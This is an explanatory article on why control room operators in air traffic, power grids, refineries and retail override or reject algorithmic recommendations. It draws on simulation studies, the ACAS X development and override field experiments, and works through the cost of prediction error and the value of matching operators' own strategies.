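# Why control room operators reject better algorithms, and how trust in decision-support tools is built

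## Control rooms, recommendations and the terms of the problem

Air traffic controllers and power grid operators run live systems from control rooms. Their software has long shown them what is happening, and some of it now also recommends what to do next. Skilled operators reject a fair number of these recommendations, including some that are the best available by the software's own measure. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) describes one such rejection click by click, from a simulation that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran with twelve working controllers.

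A red indicator on the radar display warned of a conflict, meaning that two aircraft were predicted to come closer than the rules allow. The controller clicked on it, and a menu opened with the computed solutions ranked and the best one highlighted. He did not like the altitude it proposed for flight SWA576. At 13.5 seconds he turned to another menu to pick his own, at 20.9 seconds he chose 40,000 feet, and at 32.1 seconds he sent the new altitude to the aircraft by data link.

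He objected because the ranking ignored the rule that westbound flights in that airspace cruise at even thousands of feet and eastbound flights at odd ones. (The system had this information, since one of the tool's menus coloured a wrong-direction altitude yellow.) Hah and colleagues put the time lost at about 20 seconds, and suspected that such episodes gave controllers a poor impression of the whole tool. Even so, all twelve rated it useful, and eleven wanted it on at least one of the two desks that work a sector. A controller can still want to keep the software after refusing one of its advisories, which are specific actions that it recommends and that the operator may accept, change or reject.

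### The controller's work

En-route controllers look after aircraft between airports, mostly at cruising altitude. Each works a sector, a block of airspace with fixed sides and a floor or ceiling, and hands every aircraft on to the next sector at a heading and altitude agreed with the controller there. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed two British operations rooms and talked at length with twelve controllers. They found that controllers put safety first, followed by orderliness (giving as few instructions as possible) and expedition (getting aircraft through without delay). Because controllers want to give few instructions, they may consider a solution that saves fuel with three small turns worse than one that needs a single climb.

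The controller acts by issuing clearances for a new heading, speed or flight level (an altitude in hundreds of feet, so level 390 is 39,000 feet). *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control Operational Procedures* (2026) distinguishes a clearance, which authorises an aircraft to proceed under stated conditions, from an instruction, which directs the pilot to do something. People in the field often use "clearance" for both. The pilot reads the safety-related parts back, and the controller listens for mistakes.

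In most en-route airspace, any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. One aircraft may therefore cross directly above another if there are at least 1,000 feet between them.

One of the losses of separation in the FAA simulation shows how quickly aircraft can lose both margins in an ordinary situation. A controller cleared one aircraft to climb from 37,000 to 39,000 feet and, a little over two minutes later, cleared another to climb from 38,000 to 40,000. The second aircraft had to pass through 39,000 feet, where the first was now cruising. The automatic alert came on when the two were 23 miles apart. Seventy-six seconds later, they were less than 5 miles apart horizontally and about 100 feet apart vertically.

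Most of the job is therefore prediction, and controllers already have software that helps with it. They do not assume its warnings are correct. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield that at least half of the potential conflicts one tool flagged "were never conflicts", and that the skill was in weeding them out. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and had learned where to be careful with the rest.

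### The grid operator's work

A transmission system operator is the company that runs the high-voltage network of a country or region. Its control room staff cannot send electricity down a chosen line the way an air traffic controller sends an aircraft down a chosen route, because electricity spreads over all the available lines according to their electrical properties. A line that carries more than its limit is congested. It heats up and sags, and protective equipment may disconnect it, which pushes its load on to neighbouring lines. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that congestion can in this way set off a chain of failures that ends in a large blackout.

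Operators mostly act before any line overloads, because a rule called N-1 security requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts, share a flow of 1,200. Each carries 600, which is within its limit. But if either line fails, the other has to carry all 1,200, so the grid already breaks the N-1 rule and the operator has to bring the flow down to 1,000 or open another path. Operators usually do this by switching connections at substations, which changes how the power divides, or by having power plants raise or lower their output, which usually costs money.

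According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, grid engineers have had little automated help in choosing among these measures. They try one idea after another, using experience, forecasts and simulation. GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room, looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators a set of plans for preventing congestion. These operators have far more time to consider a plan than a controller with a conflict three minutes away. In both rooms, however, the operator is judging a remedy for a problem that has not happened yet and will not happen if all goes well.

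### The path of an advisory

Advisories in air traffic control are based mainly on positions, altitudes, speeds and flight plans, while those on the power grid are based on measurements and forecasts, including forecasts of wind and sun. The operator often has information that the computer lacks. *Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition* (Hunt, Homola and colleagues, 2014) describes a NASA simulation in which a controller solved a conflict and saw the same warning return seconds later, because the pilot had not finished carrying out the change. The controller stopped the software from sending a second, different solution.

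The next step, prediction, is a short calculation for two aircraft at the same level in straight, steady flight. If **r** and **v** are the position and velocity of one aircraft relative to the other, they are closest at time t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², when the distance between them is |**r** + **v**t|. This distance is called the closest point of approach, and software reports a conflict when it falls below the minimum.

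The result is sensitive to small errors. If an aircraft is 40 miles ahead of another and 6 miles to the side, and the gap ahead is closing at 480 knots, they will pass in five minutes, 6 miles apart, without a conflict. If the direction of the relative motion shifts two degrees towards the other aircraft, they will pass 4.6 miles apart. Climbs and descents make prediction harder still, since aircraft climb at different rates. In the two sectors of the NASA simulation where controllers intervened most, 29 of the 40 conflicts in which they blocked the software involved one level aircraft and one climbing or descending.

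The third step is optimisation. The software searches for the action that best minimises or maximises a quantity called the objective function. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues built an optimiser to avoid losses of separation while keeping each aircraft close to its planned path. It used a geometric method in which each aircraft is repelled by other aircraft and attracted to its destination, and a learning algorithm tuned the distance to aim for and how far ahead to act. Anything outside the objective function and its constraints, such as the rule about odd and even altitudes, does not affect which action the software selects as optimal.

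The result then has to appear on a screen. The FAA tool could list six ranked solutions for one pair of aircraft. In one example, the top solution was to turn one aircraft five degrees right and, two minutes later, send it on a direct course back to its route. Lower-ranked solutions included descents to 33,000 feet, speed changes and a wider turn. Westin and colleagues showed a single recommended heading. Depending on the run, it appeared as a line alone, with a diagram of the headings to avoid, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

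Operators now check the advisory against whatever else they know, such as the other traffic, local rules and the next sector's workload. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes controllers comparing one tool with another and watching for the kinds of case a tool tends to get wrong. In British training, controllers learn never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

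The controller's response comes last, and it is seldom a plain yes or no. Westin and colleagues distinguished between accepting an advisory unchanged, nudging it (by five degrees, say), adjusting it (a left turn instead of a right), changing it to a climb or descent, and rejecting it. Only their Swedish group had a reject button; the controllers in Italy did not. Acceptance rates are hard to compare across experiments because a researcher who counts a nudge as acceptance will report a much higher rate than one who does not.

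Tools also differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. The FAA tool waited for a controller to choose, while the software in the NASA simulation sent its solutions to the aircraft automatically unless the controller had blocked it. How much authority to give a machine, and when, is a separate design decision.

### Acceptance, trust and reliance

In the narrow sense, acceptance means that the operator carries out a particular advisory, perhaps with small changes. Writers also use the word for a general willingness to have a tool on the desk, and the twelve FAA controllers show how much the two senses can differ. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the tool will serve the operator well in a situation where it might not, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output.

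Operators can rely on a tool without trusting it much when they are too busy to work out an alternative, and they can think well of a tool and still not use it. Some of the FAA controllers rated the advisories useful, but less so when traffic was heavy, because the menus took too many steps.

Disuse is rejecting a tool when it is right, and over-reliance is accepting it when it is wrong. Trust calibration means matching trust to the tool's reliability in each kind of situation, and researchers have several ways to measure how well an operator does this.

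All three definitions depend on knowing when the tool is right, which is often difficult. Only one of the possible clearances reaches the aircraft, so nobody sees how the others would have turned out. The altitude at the top of the list for SWA576 may well have kept the aircraft apart, but it broke a rule of the airspace. A rejection rate alone therefore does not measure disuse.

### What is at stake in a refusal

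Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, warn that low acceptance of a good tool could harm both safety and performance. The FAA simulation gives some idea of how much is lost when the tool it tested goes unused. Controllers had fewer short-notice conflict alerts when the advisories were available, which suggests they were solving problems earlier, but workload and distance flown did not change. All twelve controllers said they had too little training, so the trial may understate what the tool could do.

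Operators also catch errors by refusing recommendations. In the NASA simulation, one controller saw a warning about two aircraft, COA7081 and TCF9959, and blocked the software from messaging either one. The computed turn still appeared on the display. The controller waited, apparently confident that the climbing aircraft would be clear in time, and the conflict disappeared with no change to either flight. In the two sectors where controllers used the block most, they waited out 19 of the 40 concerned conflicts, which Hunt and colleagues classed as false alerts. The evidence is thin (five controllers, one day of data), and a needless turn is usually a nuisance rather than a danger. Blocking an aircraft also stopped routine automatic messages to it, such as changes of radio frequency, and the controller had to keep an eye on it until the block was removed.

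The balance depends on the kind of decision. SMART, which the FAA launched in September 2026, combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers foresee congestion and bad weather, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* calls it a planning layer and leaves controllers responsible for separation. A manager who doubts a proposed departure time can usually ask about it before the flight leaves, but a controller with a conflict two minutes away has to choose between the tool's judgement and their own.

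Researchers have offered several explanations for why operators reject recommendations, and more than one may apply to the same case. The objective function may omit a constraint that the operator has to respect. The solution may be sound but unlike the one the operator would have chosen, or it may look wrong. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that optimised paths often seem erratic or robotic to controllers and are awkward to put into standard radio phrases. Operators are accountable for the outcome, which may make them prefer their own judgement to a machine's. Earlier false alarms may have made them cautious, or the display may give them no reason to agree with the recommendation.

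Some refusals may have little to do with the quality of the advice. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project investigated why controllers had rejected 61 of 256 advisories that, unknown to them, replayed their own earlier solutions. One suggested explanation is that people do not always solve the same problem the same way. In the NASA simulation, where the software did nearly all the work, one controller blocked it for a reason that a better algorithm would not have removed: "Since I'm not doing anything, let me NU those." NU was the keyboard command for the block.

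## What a proof of optimality leaves out

A proof that an advisory is optimal shows that no other permitted action would score better on the objective function if the software's predictions came true. No operator can offer that guarantee, but the proof does not cover a factor missing from the objective function, a rule missing from the constraints, or an aircraft that climbs more slowly than predicted. A controller can accept the mathematics and still have good reason to refuse the advisory, as the one handling SWA576 did when the top-ranked altitude was wrong for the direction of flight.

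### Two ways past the same aircraft

Suppose two aircraft at the same level are in conflict, the minimum separation is 5 nautical miles, and the objective function counts only extra distance flown. Option A is a slight turn that adds 1.0 mile, and the aircraft are predicted to be 5.5 miles apart at their closest. Option B is a wider turn that adds 2.5 miles, with a predicted closest distance of 8 miles. Both keep the aircraft far enough apart and A is 1.5 miles shorter, so if the predictions are exact, A is optimal and B wastes fuel.

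Real predictions are inexact. In the earlier example of two converging aircraft, a two-degree change of direction moved the closest approach by 1.4 miles. Suppose the error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 miles. A has half a mile to spare, a third of a standard deviation, so it falls short about 37% of the time. B has 3 miles to spare, or two standard deviations, and falls short about 2% of the time.

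Whenever the aircraft turn out to be heading for less than 5 miles, the controller has to issue a second clearance late. Let C be the cost of that late correction, expressed in miles of flying so that it can stand for the distance, the work and the added risk together. The expected costs are:

- A: 1.0 + 0.369 × C
- B: 2.5 + 0.023 × C

B is cheaper once 0.346 × C exceeds 1.5, which happens when C is more than about 4.3 miles. If a late correction is as bad as ten miles of flying, A costs 4.7 miles and B costs 2.7. The answer changes a great deal if the prediction is better than this:

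| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that A falls below 5 miles | Chance that B falls below 5 miles | B is better if a late correction costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 miles | 2.3% | almost zero | 66 miles |
| 0.5 miles | 15.9% | almost zero | 9.5 miles |
| 1.0 mile | 30.9% | 0.1% | 4.9 miles |
| 1.5 miles | 36.9% | 2.3% | 4.3 miles |

A controller who rejects A is in effect judging how accurate the prediction is and how much trouble a late correction would be, and could be wrong about either. Controllers also differ in how much margin they like. The optimiser could make the same judgement, and would select B, if engineers gave it the size of the prediction error and a value for C. When the objective function includes only distance, the optimiser tends to select solutions close to the limit, because extra margin adds miles without improving the score.

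### Work the algorithm did not count

The effort of carrying out a solution is harder to put into an objective function than distance is, and a NASA simulation from August 2012 suggests that controllers give that effort a good deal of weight. The study of blocked solutions described earlier came from the most automated part of that simulation. *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, examined a part in which five controllers remained in charge of separation and could ask the software to resolve a conflict. Traffic was about 50% heavier than normal. Half the aircraft could receive a new route by data link, but for the other half the controller had to read the clearance over the radio and then enter the change by hand.

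Over six 40-minute runs, the software displayed 258 resolutions. Controllers carried out 118 (46%) and rejected 140. They rejected 74% of resolutions for aircraft without data link, compared with 47% for aircraft with it. They rejected 75% of resolutions that moved another controller's aircraft, which required extra coordination, compared with 51% for their own aircraft. They rejected 67% of resolutions when the predicted loss of separation was outside their sector, compared with 45% when it was inside.

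The algorithm looked for efficient routes that kept aircraft safely separated. Such a route can still require a radio call, a manual entry and an agreement with the next sector. This work can explain only part of the rejections. If controllers had rejected resolutions for radio-only aircraft at the same rate as those for other aircraft, there would have been about 117 rejections instead of 140.

Homola and colleagues reviewed video of all 140 cases to see what the controllers did next. Most often the controller tried to solve the conflict by moving the other aircraft. The next most common response was to change the kind of manoeuvre, typically by assigning an altitude when the software had proposed a turn. In other cases the controller let the aircraft continue into the next sector. The researchers inferred the reasons from these patterns, without asking the controllers to explain each decision.

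The same five people rated their confidence in the resolver at an average of 5.5 out of 7 and consistently displayed about 43 resolutions per run, which suggests they didn't think it was a bad tool. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers were sometimes "testing the waters", calling up a resolution to see how a route would fit with the surrounding traffic before deciding for themselves. If so, the resolver was useful in some of the 140 cases where controllers rejected its resolution.

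The simulation does not show how many refusals were right, because nobody compared the rejected routes with what the controllers did instead. An operator's objective function can be incomplete, just as an algorithm's can, so some refusals may have helped one controller but made another's job harder. For example, a controller who leaves a conflict for the next sector saves work but gives the next controller less time to deal with it.

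Controllers' choices also changed when some clearances became easier to issue. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, compared parts of the NASA simulation. Altitude changes made up 82% of resolutions when controllers had to give every new route by voice, and 61% when they could send new routes to half the aircraft by data link. Traffic was heavier in the second case, so data link may not fully explain the difference, but reading out a new route is laborious, while a new altitude takes a few words.

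When the software worked alone, it rarely used altitude to keep aircraft apart. A controller can stop a climbing aircraft below crossing traffic and clear it higher a minute later, but Mercer and colleagues note that such stepped climbs were hard to send by data link. An optimiser can only find the best of the actions available to it, and stepped climbs, a standard controlling technique, were barely available.

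An algorithm can also optimise each aircraft's path and miss a better arrangement of the whole group. Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues discussed this with one controller for *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution* (2021). The controller had over 20 years of experience and was from the Southern California facility that handles traffic near the region's airports. They met three times in February 2014, and the researchers explicitly draw no general conclusions.

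The controller's main example was the order of arrivals. Aircraft leave turbulence behind them, so the spacing depends on which one is in front. In the standards that Surakitbanharn and colleagues use, a light aircraft must stay 6 miles behind a heavy one, a heavy aircraft must stay 4 miles behind another heavy one, and any aircraft must stay 3 miles behind a light one. Four arrivals in the order heavy, light, heavy, light take up 6 + 3 + 6 = 15 miles. In the order light, light, heavy, heavy, they take up 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. Software that finds the shortest path for each aircraft on a first-come, first-served basis will not produce the tighter sequence, so the controller may have to override it in busy traffic.

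### Information that never reached the computer

The same controller described knowledge that would be hard to find in any flight plan. One airline's aircraft tended to keep their speed up on the way in, so controllers spaced them accordingly. Certain areas were prone to sudden flight restrictions. A cargo company with two aircraft bound for San Diego from different places preferred them to land close together, probably so that the loaders and delivery trucks would not have to wait. An algorithm that separated the two aircraft to save a minute of flying would have made the company's operation worse, even though it saved fuel.

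Missing information can do more harm than this. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) describes a case from a study of oil refineries that included visits to more than five sites. One unit breaks heavy oil into petrol and other products with a hot catalyst. A control loop monitors the temperature and, if it drops, opens a valve to let in more catalyst. This works as long as the air supply is constant. In this case, a blower failed and the unit lost half its air, so the temperature fell. The loop had no measurement of air flow, so it would have added catalyst, which cools the unit further in these conditions.

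Operators dealt with this by entering a falsely low target temperature so that the loop would not move the valve. The plant's official procedure recommended this workaround. This was an ordinary feedback loop, not an optimiser, but a more sophisticated algorithm with the same measurements could make the same mistake.

### Why plant operators switch optimisers off

Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills have used optimisers for decades, usually model predictive control, which came into industrial use around 1980. At short intervals, the control software uses a model of the plant to predict how temperatures, pressures and flows would respond to possible adjustments, then makes the adjustments predicted to best meet its objectives. Operators can and do switch it off.

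Nobody seems to have a good figure for how often operators reject better algorithms. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites a Shell survey in which advanced control was running 86% of the time and a study of ethylene plants that found 77%, but those figures reflect downtime from every cause, not just operator rejection. In The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off*, a control engineer shares the frustration of colleagues whose systems end up unused, but grants that operators often have genuine reasons.

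One reason is that the model goes out of date. Raw materials change and equipment wears, so an adjustment that was optimal when engineers first measured the plant may be a poor one three years later. Oil & Gas Journal reports that these systems commonly deliver only half their original value within that time.

Operators may also want more room to recover than the optimiser leaves them. Krebsbach and Musliner observed that advanced control pushes a plant into the "corners" of its permitted range, where profit is highest. As with advisory A, the solution with the best score leaves the least margin. Because the plant is already close to its limits, conditions deteriorate quickly if one of the optimiser's assumptions fails. Operators typically then turn the system off and begin their recovery from a bad position.

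But operators also switch off controllers that are working properly. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues give an example from a paper machine in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*. Steam pressure in two dryer sections controls the moisture of the paper at two points, and a disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target. The older system, which has a separate control loop for each reading, returns the first to target, but the second stays off because its steam pressure has reached its limit. The predictive controller lets the first reading drop below target because this brings the second closer to target.

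An operator used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted. According to Forbes and colleagues, operators may turn the system off whenever they do not understand what it is doing, and sometimes leave it off for the rest of the shift. If the objective function weights the two readings correctly, turning the controller off makes the paper worse. To the operator, though, this may look no different from turning it off because its model is outdated.

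### Changing the objective function instead

Engineers can also treat an expert's objection as a sign that the objective function is incomplete. The developers of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, did this on a large scale. Airliners already carry a last-resort system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X replaces TCAS's hand-written rules with a table of advice that a computer calculates in advance by solving a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can lead to several next situations with given probabilities. The computer finds the advice with the lowest expected total cost, taking into account uncertainty about how the aircraft will move.

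The first optimized version of the next-generation collision avoidance system was unacceptable, even though its estimated risk of a near mid-air collision, the main safety measure, was substantially lower than that of TCAS. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that this version reversed its advice, from climb to descend or the other way round, nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulation it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the encounter. It also told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54% more often, although pilots are generally reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them.

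Specialists worked through nine versions in fifteen months. They ran both systems on more than 100,000 encounters recorded in real traffic, examined hundreds one by one, and changed the penalties to discourage the unwanted behavior they found. They raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised rate of climb or descent and the aircraft's current rate.

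The ninth version issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS and 53% fewer altitude crossings, and its collision risk was 59% lower. But it strengthened its advice partway through an encounter 6% more often, because it begins with the mildest instruction that should be safe. Holland and colleagues obtained these results in simulation with a standard model of how pilots respond, which probably understates the harm a confusing reversal would do in a real cockpit. Professional pilots evaluated the system before it became an international standard in 2018, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023).

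People had to choose the penalty for each outcome, because no theorem determines it. Castle (2014), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, gives example penalties of 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.01 for an alert, so a hundred alerts count as much as one near-collision. Castle also describes an automated search that pauses about once a week so that analysts can review the results and adjust the objective function to their preferences. The choice also depends on where the aircraft is flying. Smith (2013) found that settings tuned for en-route flight were not appropriate for approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, and proposed a separate mode for those approaches.

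### Overrides with nothing behind them

Operators also override when they have no extra information, and some of what they believe about the system is wrong. Krebsbach and Musliner repeatedly saw refinery operators depart from written procedures. An operator told to close a valve gradually over half an hour might close it in two large steps a few minutes apart, then spend hours stabilising the plant without realising that the large steps had caused the problem. A trainer who recorded such mistakes said he would not raise them with the operator for fear of giving offence, which left the operator little chance of learning from them.

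The ideal way to measure what overrides are worth is to ignore some at random and compare the results. No one would do this to a controller with live traffic, but companies have done it in retail. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a seller of car parts whose software chose poorly performing products to remove from each store. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the software's choices. In a twelve-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

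For products new to the market, however, the buyers' interventions raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The software had little sales history to learn from for these products, but buyers could ask their contacts at the manufacturers, who were already supplying car dealers with the same parts for warranty repairs. The researchers learned of these conversations from interviews, and their explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not test it directly. Most of the products were older, and the buyers' interventions on those lost money.

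*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. The first covered 32,000 products and blocked only the overrides that a company formula predicted would do badly, and profits rose. The second covered 650,000 products and blocked every override. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly. In that experiment, the overrides that the formula rated highly had increased profits.

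Managers at Zalando follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set a single discount for all countries, while the algorithm can set a different one in each, so an override could add some information and discard other information. Huelden and colleagues could predict fairly well which effect would be larger, using a formula that compared the profit margins the company's own forecasts gave for the manager's price and the algorithm's. On average the formula sorted the overrides usefully, even though it might be expected to penalise those based on information missing from the forecasts.

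The value of an override also depends on how good the algorithm is. Columbia Business School describes a company that let its sales force adjust prices locally. Central prices optimised for each market, using information the company already had, could have raised profits by up to 27% over what it earned. This figure was calculated, not tested in a trial, but it suggests that people who improve on a crude algorithm can worsen the results of a better one.

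None of these percentages carries over to a control room. A buyer makes thousands of similar decisions, has weeks to think, and loses some money on a bad one. A controller has minutes, and may refuse a recommendation partly to avoid a rare and very serious outcome that would hardly show up in a year of average results. The retail experiments do undermine the idea that experience alone justifies an override, because the buyers were experienced across the whole range but added value in only one part of it. Some of their unsuccessful overrides may have come from a distrust of algorithms that had little to do with merit.

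### When an override improves the result

The condition can be written down. Let J be the cost that the software minimises, and H the expected cost of everything else that matters, including the consequences of prediction error. The software recommends A and the operator prefers B. Since A is optimal, J(A) is no greater than J(B). The override improves the expected result when

H(A) − H(B) > J(B) − J(A)

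For an override to be better, the operator has to gain more on what the algorithm leaves out than they lose on what it counts. For the two aircraft, the left-hand side is 0.346 × C and the right-hand side is 1.5 miles. If A breaks a rule that allows no exceptions, H(A) is in effect infinite and any lawful alternative is better. If the objective function, the information and the predictions are complete, the left-hand side is zero and an override can at best tie.

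In practice the operator has only an estimate of H. Suppose the controller cannot tell whether the prediction for a particular conflict is exact or carries the 1.5-mile error. Choosing B adds 1.5 miles of flying either way, but saves the equivalent of 0.346 × C miles if the error is present. If a late correction is as bad as 10 extra miles of flying (C = 10), B is worth choosing when the chance of the error is above about 43%. If it is as bad as 30 extra miles, the threshold falls to about 14%.

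When late corrections are burdensome, a controller can therefore be right to refuse a series of advisories, even if most of them would have worked well. A researcher who counted only how many of the rejected advisories were safe would record those refusals as disuse.

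## Recommendations that differ from the operator's own method

A controller may also refuse a safe and efficient advisory because they would have solved the conflict another way. Suppose two aircraft at the same level and speed are on paths that cross at a right angle. The controller can turn the first behind the second, turn the second behind the first, send one ahead of the other, or turn both a little. Under the international right-of-way rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right gives way. Westin (2017) notes in *Strategic Conformance* that controllers often do not follow this rule. Many turn one aircraft behind the other because this leaves them little to monitor. Others turn both slightly, which they consider fairer to the two flights.

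An optimiser could select any of these solutions, depending on its objective function. Strategic conformance is the degree to which a tool's way of solving problems matches the individual operator's. The term covers both the solution and the reasoning behind it, but the operator sees only the solution and has to infer the reasoning. A tool can therefore appear to share a controller's approach when it reached the same heading by a different calculation.

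### Why a match might raise acceptance

Kirwan and Flynn argued for matching advisories to controllers' own methods while working on CORA, a tool that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, planned to build around those methods. Their main argument was that controllers can decide faster when an advisory resembles what they might have thought of, because they can quickly see the reason for it. An unfamiliar advisory takes longer to check, and a busy controller may find it easier to reject it.

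A matching advisory is also more likely to fit the controller's plan for the rest of the traffic. A controller who intends to turn one aircraft has usually considered where it will be in five minutes and who else will need that airspace. Moving the other aircraft may be just as good for the two aircraft, but the controller then has to work out the effects on other traffic again. In the NASA simulation described earlier, controllers who rejected a resolution most often tried to move the other aircraft instead.

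Kirwan and Flynn also expected controllers to notice more easily when a familiar method went wrong. Westin describes some support for this from Goodrich and Boer's experiments with a cruise control that copied drivers' habits of braking, regulating speed and keeping their distance. Drivers trusted the matched version more and were better at recognising its limits and taking back control.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

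To test the idea properly, researchers needed a tool that would solve a conflict exactly as a particular controller would. They could not build one, so in MUFASA, a European project on the acceptance of automation, they recorded controllers solving conflicts by hand and then presented the recordings to them as a machine's advice.

Sixteen people from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve were active en-route controllers, three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one worked in a tower. They averaged 2.5 years' experience. In the first week they handled two-minute traffic scenarios, each with one planned conflict. All the aircraft flew at the same level, so controllers could only turn them or change their speed. When a controller selected an aircraft, a ring appeared around it, with colours marking the headings that would bring it too close to another.

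The researchers spent two weeks preparing the advisories, then brought back the same scenarios for the final week, with the map rotated and the exit points renamed so that nobody would recognise them. An advisory now appeared on the ring, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half the advisories replayed the controller's own solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's, which also worked but used a different aircraft or manoeuvre. The researchers told the controllers that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

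Each controller received 32 advisories, making 512 in all:

| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Agreement rating, standardised so that the average is 0 | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

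If matching made no difference, gaps as large as those in acceptance, agreement and overall response time would each occur by chance in less than one in a hundred experiments. Controllers responded faster to their own solutions whether they accepted or rejected them, which fits the argument that a familiar solution is quicker to check. Saving one second is a small gain, but the savings may add up when several conflicts need attention.

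Matching cut rejections by about two-fifths, from 111 to 64. The amount of traffic had nearly as large an effect. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. They may have been too rushed in busy traffic to evaluate the advice fully. Westin later favoured another explanation, that controllers evaluated the advice adequately in both conditions but used the spare time in quiet traffic to try alternatives.

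The experiment compared one human solution with another, so it does not show how often controllers would have accepted a solution calculated by an optimiser. Such a solution might have looked stranger than a colleague's, or it might have been visibly better. The experiment also could do little to test the argument about the controller's wider plan, because the researchers timed the advisories to appear before controllers had solved the conflict themselves and tried to keep other aircraft from interfering with it. In a real sector the controller may already have a plan, and a mismatch with it could matter more.

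### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers had rejected about a quarter of their own solutions (64 by Westin's count, and 61 by TU Delft's, mentioned earlier). In their 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible reasons: controllers might be inconsistent, they might distrust advice from a machine, or the display might not show them enough. They ran simulations with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine trainees and five experienced.

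To measure consistency, the researchers gave all fourteen controllers the same right-angle conflict four times, disguised and mixed in with other scenarios. They classified the solutions in several ways, such as by which aircraft the controller moved or which one ended up in front. They counted a controller as consistent if at least three of the four solutions agreed. This standard is easy to meet when there are only two options, because a person tossing a coin would meet it 62.5% of the time. Eleven of the fourteen were consistent in whether they sent the aircraft they turned behind the other or in front of it, compared with about nine expected from coin tosses.

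Other results suggest that the habits were real but rather general. Ten of the fourteen controllers did the same thing all four times on at least one of the four classifications. On a single two-way choice, chance alone would produce that one time in eight, although having four classifications gives more opportunities for this to happen by chance. Controllers were much less consistent about details such as the direction of a turn. Westin went back to the Shannon recordings and found 32 different solutions in 63 attempts at one conflict. In another, all sixteen controllers consistently left the same aircraft ahead, so there was no individual preference for a tool to match.

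Inconsistency can explain some of the rejected replays, but controllers would have to be quite inconsistent for it to explain them all. Suppose they always accept the solution they would choose today and reject 43% of other solutions, the rate at which they rejected their colleagues'. To reject 25% of their own solutions, they would need to have changed their preference in about 58% of cases. Some may have changed it for good reason. The scenario continued after each solution, so a controller who saw their own turn work out poorly in the first week might well reject it in the fourth.

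To test whether the five experienced controllers distrusted machines, the researchers labelled some advisories as coming from another controller and others as coming from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20, which left almost no room for the label to make a difference. At the Shannon group's acceptance rate, they would have accepted about 13. Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, and one participant said they had "no reason to distrust them".

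In a questionnaire, the experienced group slightly favoured the human adviser, rating its solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were equivalent under both labels. With five people, this is only a hint of a preference. The study does show that controllers can have an opinion about the source without it affecting whether they accept the advice, at least in a simulation where all the advice is safe. Experiments on algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement over an algorithm known to perform better, have tested the question on a larger scale.

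The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One was the ring from Shannon, which showed the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed the safe combinations of heading and speed. The trainees found the fuller display easier to understand, but accepted the same proportion of advisories with both. They accepted 77.8% of matching advisories and 66.7% of non-matching ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

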